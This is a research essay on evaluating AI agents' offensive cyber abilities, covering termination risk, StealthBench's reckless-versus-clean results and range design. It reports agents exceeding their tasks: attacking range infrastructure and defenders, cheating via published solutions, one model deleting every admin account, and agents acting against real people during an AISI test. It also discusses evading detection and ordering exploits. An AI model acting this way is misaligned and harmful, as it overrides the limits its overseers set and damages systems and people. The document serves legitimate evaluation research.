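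The case is also unusual because many agents worked at once and shared what they found. If one failed, the others could continue, sometimes with its notes. A response had to stop every agent to end the operation. An intruder running a single agent would be easier to remove.

OpenAI says the agents also tried attacks that failed. These failures would be the best data available on $h$ for AI agents if someone established how many there were and which ones Hugging Face noticed. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. That period excludes the June alert, the outage and OpenAI's discovery of the attack.

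The agents may also have caused fewer crashes than a reckless intruder would have. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The dates alone don't show whether a failed action or a successful one led to the agents' detection.

### How far the evidence narrows the termination risk

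None of the 26 noisy events from the two CISA assessments ended an operation, which allows a rough calculation. Assuming the events were independent, the chance of seeing no terminations would be 88% if $h$ were 0.5% and 26% if $h$ were 5%. That chance drops below 5% only when $h$ is above about 11%.

The best field data are therefore compatible with both of the values at the start of this section. Even the 11% ceiling is less certain than it looks, because the events came from only two organisations, and those in the same organisation faced the same staff and software.

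The events were noisy, which probably makes these estimates too high. But the red teams had access to many machines, which makes the estimates too low for an intruder with a single foothold. Four or five of the events (15% to 19%) caused a team to lose some access, and a similar loss in the first hour of an intrusion might end it.

This evidence is not enough to give a defensible range of $h$ for each kind of network. Where nobody reads alerts, the risk from human responders is close to zero, and the remaining risk comes from automatic blocking and outages that people can't ignore. The SILENTSHIELD agency was close to this for five months. For large organisations with good tools and patchy follow-up, $h$ could plausibly be anything from a fraction of a percent to about 10% per failure once the intruder holds several machines. For closely monitored networks, none of these assessments or incidents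 provides a figure, and the 26% in the earlier example could be far too high or too low.

A company can learn more about its own network by staging harmless failures and recording what its staff do. If $h$ were 5%, about 60 staged failures would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one effective response. If none of the 60 led to an effective response, an intruder's mistakes would probably offer the company little protection, and it should take a high score on a cyber range more seriously.

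## How AI agents behave when mistakes count

How long an intruder survives in a network depends on how many mistakes they make and how likely each one is to get them thrown out. In the earlier example with a 5% termination risk, an agent that made 40 mistakes had an 8% chance of success, while one that made only 10 had a 36% chance. Agents in undefended ranges make many mistakes. They may be unable to work more carefully, or the range may give them no reason to.

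### When carelessness pays

Suppose an agent can attempt a step in two ways. A quick attempt uses 100,000 tokens and works 30% of the time. A careful attempt, in which the agent first checks what it is dealing with, uses 300,000 tokens and works 60% of the time. If the agent can retry after a failure without penalty, the quick method takes about 333,000 tokens per success on average and the careful method takes 500,000, so the careless agent gets further with the same number of tokens.

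Now suppose each failure has a 20% chance of ending the operation. With no limit on tokens, the earlier formula $p/(p+h-ph)$ gives a 68% chance of completing the step with the quick method and 88% with the careful one. The chance of completing ten such steps is about 2% with the quick method and 29% with the careful one.

An evaluator who sees an agent use the quick method in a range can't tell whether it would switch to the careful one in a real network. If it would, the range overstates its chances much less. The evaluator could learn more by comparing the agent's default behaviour, when nobody mentions the consequences of failure, with its behaviour after someone tells it that they are serious, or after training in which failures lowered its reward. An agent that is careless by default may be unable to work carefully, or may just not do so unprompted. Carelessness is better evidence of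 inability if it persists despite clear instructions, and stronger evidence still if it persists after training against it.

### Clean and reckless solutions

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measured how AI agents behave by default. Dawson and Wood, who are security researchers, had used agents to look for flaws in live services and had seen the agents make mistakes a professional would avoid. One agent found a working key to a company's service, then included the key in a file it uploaded to that company. Within hours, the key no longer worked.

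Dawson and Wood collected 11 such incidents and built 14 small test environments based on them. Each environment has a clean solution and a reckless one. For example, to prove that it can change user accounts, an agent can create a test account or alter the real administrator's account. Dawson and Wood prompted the agent to investigate a service, demonstrate any weakness and recover a flag, without mentioning stealth or damage.

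Eight models produced 771 usable runs. Three AI judges then read the full record of each run and decided, using written criteria for the task, whether the agent had been careless. The majority decided the verdict. Dawson and Wood report three measures:

- The clean success rate, which they call "safe success", is the share of all valid runs in which the agent solved the task and the panel found no lapse.
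- The reckless solve rate is the share of all valid runs in which the agent solved the task but the panel found a lapse.
- Stealth@Solve is the judges' average score for solved runs only, from 0 for a gross lapse to 1 for perfect conduct.

The agents solved the task in 68.4% of runs, cleanly in 43.8% and recklessly in 24.5%. A little over a third of the successes were reckless. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's solutions that were clean.

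| Model | Solved | Solved cleanly | Solved recklessly | Clean share of solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 53.8% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 52.5% | 39.4% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50.4% | 36.1% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 35.7% | 22.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 34.8% | 29.0% | 55% |
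| Trinity Large | 41% | 34.8% | 6.1% | 85% |

Opus 4.8 had the highest clean success rate, 53.8%. Kimi K3 had the highest solve rate but also the highest reckless rate. Trinity Large had the best Stealth@Solve score, 0.843, and the lowest solve rate.

Dawson and Wood conclude that skill and stealth are largely independent. A simpler explanation also fits the figures, since the weaker models may have mainly solved tasks with an obvious clean solution. Of Trinity Large's 40 clean solutions, 33 came from the four tasks that agents overall solved cleanly most often. Its low reckless rate may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave on a harder task.

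### Inability or indifference

Results varied more between tasks than between models. On one task, every run ended in a clean solution because the natural way to exploit the flaw did no damage. On the task with the user accounts, agents solved 73.8% of runs but only 6.6% cleanly. Another task required the agent to receive a message from the target at an outside address. Agents solved it in 70.4% of runs, always using an address that was traceable or stayed in place afterwards. The last two tasks account for 79 of the 189 reckless solutions.

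On four tasks, no model found a clean solution, and on a fifth, only GPT-5.6 Sol did, in two of its five runs. The models may share a weakness on these tasks, clean solutions may be very hard to find, or the criteria for a clean solution may be too strict. On two of the four, agents rarely found any solution, with success rates of 7% and 21%.

Elsewhere, the same model solved a task cleanly in some runs and recklessly in others. Dawson and Wood suggest that the outcome depended on which technique the agent happened to try first. The clean runs show that the model has the skill to find the clean solution, and it might do so more often if it had a reason to prefer it.

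Other behaviour is harder to explain as a sensible shortcut. On the user-account task, Sol got the flag by changing the real administrator's account, then deleted all five existing accounts. On another task, it got the flag harmlessly, then altered an existing project. The test didn't penalise these extra actions, but they couldn't improve Sol's score either. Sol seems to have lacked a rule for when to stop. However, its results may be worse than usual because Dawson and Wood had to switch off its reasoning so that it could use the test's tools.

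Sol was also one of the three judges, all of whom condemned the run in which it deleted the accounts. It could therefore recognise the recklessness in a written account, at least when it was given written criteria and not told which model it was judging. This suggests that some of its carelessness came from failing to apply standards it could recognise as a judge, and that clear instructions might have helped.

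Dawson and Wood also examined eight reckless runs that contained detailed reasoning. The agents often understood a warning but treated it as an obstacle. For example, they looked for ways around a server's limit on how fast they could send requests. Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, but this meant using its remaining requests efficiently. In another run, an agent described a harmless approach and then did not follow it. Dawson and Wood chose these runs because the reasoning was informative, so the sample doesn't show how common such behaviour is. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what led to its actions.

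### How far to trust the reckless rate

All three judges agreed on 87.9% of runs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.834. The verdicts were therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong. No human experts checked them, and all three judges were also tested as agents, so they may overlook the kinds of lapse they commit themselves.

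The agents also faced no consequences in these tests. A judge who called a run reckless was predicting trouble, but nobody tested whether a real defender would have noticed. Many of the lapses also occurred in actions that succeeded, such as deleting an account. For both reasons, the reckless rate does not estimate the risk of termination after a failed action.

The criteria come from authorised testing, where an agent must not harm the client. An intruder may not care about harm as long as nobody notices. Deleting every administrator account would matter to an intruder too, because somebody would probably notice within hours. A client may complain if an agent leaves its private notes in a report, but an intruder writes no such report. The reckless rate counts both kinds of lapse equally.

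A time limit in the test software may have made some agents look worse. The software stopped any command after 30 seconds, while some services required agents to wait 60 seconds before trying again. The clean solution never required this wait, but an agent that had already taken the wrong approach could not easily pause, which may have encouraged it to look for a way around the limit.

The results also cover only models that would take part. Dawson and Wood left out Claude Opus 5, which refused the prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which failed to start in 87% of its runs.

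Dawson and Wood write that agents make these mistakes even when told not to. StealthBench can't support that claim, because none of its prompts contains such an instruction. The whole evaluation cost $345, so repeating it with a warning in the prompt would be cheap.

### Agents told to be stealthy

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closer to testing instructed behaviour. Its attack agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was prompted to work slowly and quietly, leave few traces and blend in with normal traffic. The agent nevertheless scanned networks and guessed passwords in bulk. In one scenario, the defender counted 6,192 password attempts. In another, the monitoring system raised 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes.

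The agent's failure to stay quiet is some evidence that it can't. But the researchers did not report how noisy the same agent was under a neutral prompt, so the instruction could have halved the noise or had no effect. Asking for stealth also doesn't explain the consequences of failure. An agent told to be quiet may not realize that its next password guess could make it lose the target.

The agent also did not act more quietly when its mistakes had consequences. In the second scenario, the defender blocked the agent's address, and the agent spent the remaining six hours trying to disguise its origin or find another way through. A human intruder might have waited a few days for the defenders to lose interest. An agent cannot do that in a run that lasts only a few hours, so its persistence may partly reflect the test.

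Narrower instructions seem to have worked better. When a defender blocked them, some agents attacked the range's own infrastructure and the defender's machine, and the researchers had to declare these targets off limits in the prompt. Another agent looked up published solutions to a practice lab, and a ban on cheating reduced this. A specific rule, such as a limit on password attempts, may therefore work better than a general request for stealth, though *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did not test such rules.

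Some of the noise arose because, in sessions of more than eight hours, the agent's software had to shorten its record of earlier work and sometimes lost passwords and scan results. The agent then scanned the same machines again or repeated attacks it had already tried, and would have done so no matter how much importance it gave to stealth. Saving findings in separate files reduced the problem but did not remove it.

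To be careful only when failure counts, an agent must recognise when it does. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation, beyond the remit of their task. The agents may have treated everything they could reach as part of the test. If so, they were behaving as they would on a cyber range in a setting where mistakes had real consequences. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and announced on October 1 that it could resume most of its testing.

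### Why scores fall when a range has a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers scored 41% to 100% without an AI defender and 0% to 55% with one. This drop doesn't directly show how failure affects an agent, because a defender can lower an attacker's score without punishing any mistakes.

Suppose an agent's chance of completing a step within ten attempts falls from 97% to 40% when a defender is present. The defender might have closed most of the weaknesses, cutting each attempt's chance of success from 30% to 5%. That would explain the fall even if failures never ended the operation. The same fall would occur if each attempt still worked 30% of the time but every failure had a 64% chance of ending the operation. More attempts would help the agent in the first case, but in the second it could improve its chances only by failing less often.

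Hardening clearly explains some of the results. The researchers ran one-hour attacks on two networks from an open-source collection called MHBench:

| Defence | Flags captured on the small network | Flags captured on the large network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with access to all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

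In the large-network runs where the attacker captured nothing, the defenders changed the firewall settings on every machine before the attacker could establish itself, which made the servers unreachable. The agent could have failed in these runs without making any mistakes. Few companies could protect themselves this way, since customers and employees would lose access too.

A defender confined to one machine achieved little on the large network. In one arrangement, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than it captured with no defender. The headline range of 0% to 55% leaves out these weaker defences, as well as the enterprise run in which the attacker took control of 11 of 13 machines despite a defender.

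The attacker's fall from 16 machines to none in one of the larger scenarios, a simulated healthcare provider and government agency, also overstates the defender's effect, because the undefended attack ran for much longer. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over all 16 machines, while the defended runs lasted less than seven hours each. In one undefended session of just over four hours, it took over only three machines, so the fairer comparison is probably between three and none.

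One of the two defenders in that scenario contributed very little. It ran on alias2-mini, a smaller model from the robotics and security company Alias Robotics. It put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the targets and never detected the attack. Strong passwords and existing limits on login attempts kept the attacker out.

The enterprise scenario better shows how detection can set an attacker back. When a defender running on Opus 4.6 changed passwords and blocked the attacker's address, the attacker needed 12 hours instead of four and took over six machines instead of 11. The attacker still gained control of the company's accounts, because it got into the monitoring system and found a new password in the logs. The new passwords caused part of the delay, though they were not a response to any particular mistake.

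### Twenty runs in the guise of known hacking groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more runs in the same enterprise and military-style scenarios. An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled attacker who pursues a target over a long period. The attack agent again ran on Opus 4.6, with a prompt based on one of five state-linked hacking groups. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

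All 10 enterprise runs ended in a compromise, with 2 to 12 machines lost. None of the 10 military runs counted as a compromise, but two ended unusually. In one, the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had finished. In the other, an exploit crashed the range's console, and the researchers recorded a draw. Evaluators would be most interested in failures like this crash, but a draw is little evidence of what the agent could have done if it had avoided the crash.

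Every run had a defender, so the results can't show how much defence reduced the attacker's success. Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the two networks mainly to their layout. The military network separated its segments more strictly, while the enterprise network let an intruder move easily once inside. The researchers also consider early password changes more important than detecting the attacker.

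Detection times support this. In one enterprise run, the defender noticed the attacker after eight minutes and still lost all 12 machines. In one military run, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses without the defender noticing, but took over nothing. The researchers' list of detection times includes four runs in which the defender never noticed the attacker, although they report three in the text.

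The agents were noisy, but the noise seldom decided the outcome, so these runs are weak evidence about how much noise hurts an attacker. A quieter agent might not have won more often in the enterprise network, where defenders failed to stop even the attacks they noticed, or in the military network, where agents could not get past the barriers between segments.

The agents were noisy even when imitating groups known for patience. Balassone and colleagues saw no attempt to hide traffic or remove traces in any of the runs, although such habits are well documented for several of the groups. Describing a stealthy group did not make the agents behave stealthily, just as asking for stealth had not in the earlier study. However, the prompts told the agents whom to imitate but not what would happen if they were caught.

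Some attacks were quiet because the agents' commands looked like ordinary administration. In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the agents took over the defender's own management software, which still had its original password, and sent commands through it. One agent took control of the whole company this way in 84 minutes without the defender noticing. The agent happened to find a route that attracted little attention; it did not choose the route for that reason.

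Some researchers on both studies have a commercial interest in the results. Several work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the enterprise and military scenarios. Alias Robotics promotes dynamic ranges on its website, in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, claiming that defenders no longer have to be slower than attackers. Yet *Synthetic APTs* declares no competing interests. These commercial ties are a reason for caution about the favourable summaries, especially those of alias2-mini. The unfavourable details, such as alias2-mini's complete failure in the enterprise scenario, are easier to believe because the company gains nothing from them.

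### Irreversible mistakes by defenders

The lack of consequences for failure can explain why attacking agents are careless, but it doesn't explain the same behavior in defending agents. An agent protecting a network has good reason to keep its own access, yet both studies describe defenders that lost it.

The alias2-mini defender in the enterprise scenario disabled password logins on its own machine before setting up another way to log in. It could not undo this, and its defence ended after four hours. Another defender, on an MHBench server, set the firewall to block all connections before adding an exception for itself. In both cases, each change was a sensible security measure, but the agent made them in the wrong order.

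The larger model, Opus 4.6, also disrupted the side it was defending. Balassone and colleagues counted five such incidents in a single run, all caused by overly aggressive hardening. In another run, a script meant to protect the company's workstations left a readable password behind, and the attacker used it.

These mistakes support the view that agents are sometimes careless because they lack the ability to be careful, not only because they lack a reason. An administrator normally checks that a new way in works before closing the old one, and an agent could easily have done the same. But the evidence comes from a few runs, and the defenders were hurrying to finish before an attack. Alias2-mini is also a fairly small model, and Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026.

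### Tasks in which mistakes are hard to undo

Another approach is to ask whether agents do worse on tasks that allow irreversible mistakes. METR did something similar in its 2025 study of long software tasks. It rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that make a task more like untidy real work, including whether an agent could make a mistake it couldn't reverse. Agents did worse on tasks with more of these factors, but METR added the factors together into one score, so the result doesn't show what the possibility of irreversible mistakes contributed.

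A June 2026 analysis of METR's tasks defined the factor more clearly. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 factors, including whether it was "cheaply reset", meaning that the agent could not get into any state that was hard to recover from. The analysis then examined whether four models from late 2025 and early 2026 did better or worse on each task than human completion time would predict.

Almost none of the factors tested had a clear relationship with the models' success. But the analysis could have missed real effects, so irreversible mistakes may still be harmful. It covered a narrow set of software tasks that a program can grade, and the ratings came from an AI model with only limited human checks.

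Even a clear result would not have shown whether agents change their behavior when mistakes count. Agents might do worse on tasks without an easy reset because they make their usual mistakes and can't repair them, or because they become more careful and run out of time. A researcher would have to count risky actions as well as successes to distinguish these explanations.

### A hardened range without people

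AISI said in April 2026 that it would add active defences to its ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, gives results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no intentional attack path. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

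The models faced no active defender in these tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no security operations centre and no person or AI system to respond to an incident. Endpoint protection can block an agent's tool, so some failures may have set the agent back, but nobody investigated why the tool had set off the protection or closed the route the agent was using. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

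AISI thinks the models can do more than it observed and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That may be right for networks like the one it built, but it doesn't extend to networks where people respond to attacks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

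The two successful models worked more deliberately than the agents that guessed thousands of passwords. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent that understands its target better may make fewer failed attempts. But experimenting on a live system also produces failures, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for a watchful defender to notice some of the failures.

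Zero Energy also shows how quickly evidence about behaviour can become outdated. Sol, one of the two most advanced models in StealthBench, never solved this range. Newer models may be more careful as well as more capable, but their skill alone is not a good reason to assume they are more careful. Kimi K3 had both the highest solve rate and the highest reckless rate in StealthBench.

### Training with costly failures

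Dawson and Wood suspect that agents are careless because training rewards them for finding and demonstrating a flaw but doesn't penalise them for the traces they leave. StealthBench can't test this hypothesis, because the prompt and the software around the model could produce the same behaviour.

The hypothesis is at least consistent with the incentives. If training rewarded only success, an agent on a limited budget would do better with the quick method from the earlier example, because it gets more successes from the same number of tokens. The careful method would do better if a failure could end the task and forfeit the reward, so an agent trained that way might learn to check first without being told to be stealthy.

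Researchers have trained attackers and defenders against each other before, but in much simpler settings. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes several such systems based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. In one, defenders trained alongside attackers became better at withstanding sophisticated attacks. The programs in these systems choose from a fixed list of abstract actions in a simulated network, and the paper says their skills don't transfer to real infrastructure.

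Balassone and colleagues propose a similar contest between language-model agents, in which each side repeatedly adapts to the other. They note that an overly aggressive attacker may reveal itself sooner, which would give it a reason to hold back. But they haven't tried this, and they warn that such learning can be extremely slow in the worst case.

Neither StealthBench nor the two studies with AI defenders trained an agent under these conditions, so their results don't show how much training could reduce carelessness. A developer could test this without training a model to hack, because some of the caution an agent learns from maintaining live services might carry over to an attack.

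## How to build failure costs into a range

To measure how much failures without consequences inflate a score, an evaluator has to run the same agent on the same network under different rules for failure. Earlier comparisons of defended and undefended ranges didn't isolate this effect, because the defenders also closed off machines and changed passwords before the agent had made a mistake. A cleaner test would change only whether crashes, lockouts and alerts have realistic consequences.

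### Rules for lasting failure

The designer first has to choose what kind of attacker and victim to simulate. If the attacker needs one particular company, the run should end when the agent loses all access to it. If any victim will do, the range should move the agent to a fresh network with its remaining tokens, and the evaluator should count how many victims it compromises within the token budget. The choice of victim also affects the result, since a small firm whose only administrator goes home at five will react differently from a bank with a night shift.

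Damage has to last until the run ends. The evaluator restores the range only between runs and turns off any tool that automatically restarts crashed programs, unless the company being simulated would have the same tool. The vulnerable services also have to be able to crash. A mock-up that returns an error message whenever an exploit fails can't show how often the exploit would have crashed the real program.

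For an imaginary company of about 200 people, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the range | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Needs this company's customer database |
| Accounts | Lock for 10 minutes after 10 wrong passwords within 10 minutes |
| Web server | Restarts by itself 30 seconds after a crash |
| File server | Stays down until an administrator restarts it, which takes 20 minutes to 2 hours on a weekday and until morning at night |
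| Monitoring | EDR on every employee's computer but only half of the servers |
| Responder | Reads one serious alert in five, after 15 minutes to 4 hours, then isolates the machine and resets the passwords used on it |
| End of the run | The agent gets the database, runs out of tokens or has no access left |

The last rule works only if the agent can lose its access. AISI's ranges start the agent inside the network. If the agent works from a machine that the responder can't control, nobody can remove it, however many alerts it sets off. The agent should therefore start on an ordinary computer in the victim's network, which the responder can isolate.

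Delays need to be set carefully because agents work at a different speed from people. A responder who takes four hours can't affect an attack that succeeds in 84 minutes, as one did in *Synthetic APTs*, but has several chances to stop one that lasts 15 hours. A delay can also outlast the run. If a file server stays down overnight and the evaluator stops the run after two hours, the crash is permanent for the agent, although a real intruder could come back the next day. A "wait" command that moves the range's clock forward would give the agent the same option.

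All this makes a range harder to build. Ghanem thinks there are so few good ranges partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

### Penalties, alert budgets and responses

Evaluators can penalize failure by deducting points, ending the run after a set number of alerts, or letting a responder act.

A score penalty is the easiest option, because the evaluator can apply it to the logs afterwards and try different sizes. But it combines progress and noise in a single number. Suppose an agent gains a point for each step and loses one for each alert. An agent that completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones with 20 alerts scores 12, the same as an agent that completes 12 steps without raising an alert and then gets stuck, although only the first agent took over the network. A penalty also doesn't change anything in the range, so the first agent may have used machines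 that a real intruder would have lost.

An alert budget might end the run at the tenth alert. Other laboratories can easily reproduce this rule, and an agent that knows about it has a reason to be careful. However, the first nine alerts have no consequence, so an agent that knows the limit may trigger nine on purpose. The tenth alert always ends the run, whereas if each alert in a real intrusion had a 5% chance of ending the operation, about 60% of intruders would survive ten. A mistyped password also counts as much as a piece of known malware, unless the designer gives them different weights.

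A responder comes closest to what happens in a real network. The agent may lose one machine but keep another, or notice the response and change its approach. But the score then also depends on how good the responder is. A scripted responder reduces this problem if it acts only on alerts, follows the same rules in every run and picks its delay at random from a stated range. An AI responder could handle more situations, but its behaviour would vary between runs, so the evaluator would need more runs.

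Actually responding to alerts is the best way to estimate an agent's chances in a real network. The evaluator should still record every alert so that they can calculate a penalty later for comparison with other tests.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* treats stealth as part of a task's difficulty instead. SOLVE+ divides an attack scenario into steps and rates how hard each would be for a human in five areas: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, reconnaissance, social engineering (manipulating people) and operational security, which includes avoiding detection. If a step's ratings are $c_1,\dots,c_n$, its overall score is

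$$\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{c_i}-(n-1)\right).$$

The hardest part of a step largely determines this score. For example, ratings of 3.0 for exploit writing and 1.9 for operational security combine to 3.2, while two ratings of 3.0 combine to 3.7. Irregular uses the same formula to combine the step scores into a scenario score, then adds up to two points for planning and coordination.

Irregular sets the ratings before any AI system takes the test, so they describe the task, not the agent's behavior. In a range that doesn't penalize noise, an agent can complete a step with a high stealth rating without being stealthy, and so seem to have a skill it never used. The ratings could still help check whether a responder works as intended, because adding one should lower the agent's success mostly on the steps where stealth is supposed to be hard.

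### Noise and crashes in earlier attack models

Researchers assigned costs to attack actions long before language-model agents. *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) gave each action a probability of success and a list of possible costs, including its running time, the network traffic it causes, and the log lines and alerts it produces.

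Sarraute and colleagues' method finds the best order in which to try several exploits against the same target. If an exploit takes time $t_1$ and works with probability $p_1$, and a second takes $t_2$, the expected time is $t_1+(1-p_1)t_2$, because the attacker needs the second only if the first fails. The expected time is shortest if the attacker starts with the exploit with the lowest ratio $t/p$. The experiments minimised only time, though the researchers note that the method would work equally well for noise.

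In this model, the order of the exploits doesn't affect the chance of success, because a failed exploit leaves the others usable. With a termination risk, the order matters. Suppose exploit A takes one minute, works half the time and takes the target down for good in half of its failures. Exploit B takes five minutes, works 40% of the time and never crashes anything. The ratio $t/p$ is 2 for A and 12.5 for B, so the time-saving plan starts with A. But the attacker then succeeds with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.5\times0.4=60\%$, compared with $0.4+0.6\times0.5=70\%$ when starting with B. To maximise the chance of success, the attacker should start with the exploit that has the highest $p/(p+h-ph)$, which is also the formula for the ceiling for repeated attempts.

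An agent that has learned to save time on a range where failures have no lasting consequences may try exploits in the wrong order on a real network, even if it knows exactly how likely each one is to work.

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012) includes crashes in its model. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which mathematically describes an agent that can't see the full state of its surroundings and has to act on probabilities. The state includes whether a program or machine has crashed, and a minority of exploits crash the machine when they fail.

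In the model, the attacker can also learn from failure. In one example, it has two exploits that work only if a certain Windows protection is off. Breaking in earns 100 points, and each action deducts 10. Before any failure, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it is worth $100\times0.2-10=10$ points on average. If the first exploit fails, the protection is probably on, and the second exploit's chance falls to about 5%. Trying it would now lose 5 points on average, so the best plan is to give up on this machine. An agent that loses no points for failures has no reason to make this calculation.

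In this model, detection only lowers the attacker's reward, and no defender takes anything away. Sarraute and colleagues set the detection penalty to zero in their example. The full model was also too slow for large networks. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the researchers had to split the problem into separate attacks on single machines, which makes it hard to represent an alert on one machine that endangers the intruder on another.

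*POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) adds a defender who can undo the attacker's changes. At each time step, the defender has a fixed chance of reversing any given change. If that chance is 2%, the attacker keeps a particular gain for 20 steps about 67% of the time. One version of the attacker doesn't know the defender's speed and learns it during the attack.

The defender in Schwartz and colleagues' paper is equally likely to act whether the attacker has been silent or has just failed noisily. This gives the attacker a reason to hurry but not to avoid mistakes. A range with a responder who checks machines on a fixed schedule would have the same flaw.

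Simulators such as NASim and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim have since given researchers ready-made networks for training and testing agents. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, and *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) still describes an action's downsides as penalties on the agent's reward. Anyone reusing a simulator to study irreversible failure should check in its code whether a failed exploit can take down a service and whether a noisy failure makes a response more likely. The older models show that a simulator can include one of these effects without the other.

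The simulated network of CAGE Challenge 2, a competition for AI defenders, has a very active defender, but failed attacks still have few consequences for the attacker. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, analysed two of the best entries, running each 1,000 times in nine set-ups. The scripted attacker didn't learn from failed attacks and tended to repeat them. Repeated attacks on a machine it already controlled did not seem to alert the defender. To give failure realistic consequences, a range therefore needs a defender whose response depends on the attacker's mistakes.

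### A commercial EDR product in a range

Evaluators could make detection more realistic by installing the security products that companies use. Prinos and Brush (2026) did this in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, using Microsoft Defender XDR in an eight-machine version of the practice network GOAD. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product. Two AI agents, one running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on a small security model from Cisco, acted as the defender and chose which of Defender's protections to switch on. The study covered 20 attacks, about 2,400 attacker actions and about 207,000 alerts.

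It doesn't show how much EDR lowers an AI attacker's chances, because the agents tested were defenders. Prinos and Brush also work for the company that sells NodeZero. But they drew three lessons that apply to any range with commercial EDR.

Defender's records are designed for security analysts, not for experiments. It reports some blocked actions only once an hour for each process. Two of the protections never logged a block within a minute of a matching attacker action, and the typical delay was 8 to 24 minutes. One of them, which is supposed to stop password theft, mostly reacted to harmless Windows activity. An evaluator who only counted alerts could blame the agent for alerts it didn't trigger and miss some of the noise it made. Comparing Defender's records with the attacker's own log solves this problem.

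Evaluators should also record which part of the defence blocked each action. Defender can restrict a user account without any instruction from the defending agent, and this automatic layer accounted for 29% to 100% of the blocks, depending on the trial. An evaluator who credited every block to the defending agent could greatly overestimate how much the agent achieved.

The product's behaviour can change during an experiment. In two attacks on the same network two days apart, with the same settings, automatic blocks rose from 111 to 991. Nearly all of them involved a single user account, the one NodeZero used to get in. A comparison between Monday's undefended runs and Wednesday's defended ones could therefore show a difference unrelated to the agent. Evaluators should alternate between conditions so that such changes affect each condition equally.

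Incomplete resets caused some of the trouble. The researchers restored the machines after each run, but alerts from earlier runs stayed in Microsoft's cloud. Defender then classified the machines as high-risk and shut down later attacks almost immediately, so several runs in a row produced hardly any results. The researchers began clearing old alerts between runs because this carryover is a fault in a test of separate attempts, although it is quite realistic for an intruder who returns to the same victim.

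### One range, four arms

An experiment could separate the effects of carefulness, damage and response by running one agent on one range in four versions, or arms:

| Arm | What the evaluator tells the agent | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Free failure | Nothing about consequences | Services restart at once, accounts don't lock and nobody responds |
| Warning only | To act as if damage may last and defenders may respond | The same as with free failure |
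| Lasting damage | The same warning | Crashes and lockouts follow the range's rules, but nobody responds |
| Damage and responder | The same warning | Crashes and lockouts follow the rules, and the responder acts on alerts |

All four arms should have the same weaknesses, token limit and monitoring software, but an alert should lead to a response only in the last one.

Comparing the free-failure and warning-only arms shows whether the agent changes its behaviour when it has a reason to be careful. A careful agent uses more tokens per step, so the warning could lower its success rate on a range that tolerates failure, even while halving its mistakes. The evaluator should therefore count failed actions per completed step as well as the success rate.

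Comparing the warning-only and lasting-damage arms isolates the effect of the damage, because the agent receives the same instructions in both. Its behaviour should be the same, apart from chance, until the first failure with a lasting effect. After that, the agent has to cope with a changed network. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) suggests that language models may be good at this, since they can ignore outdated information that a traditional program would have to delete. An agent that keeps trying to log in to a crashed server would be evidence against that.

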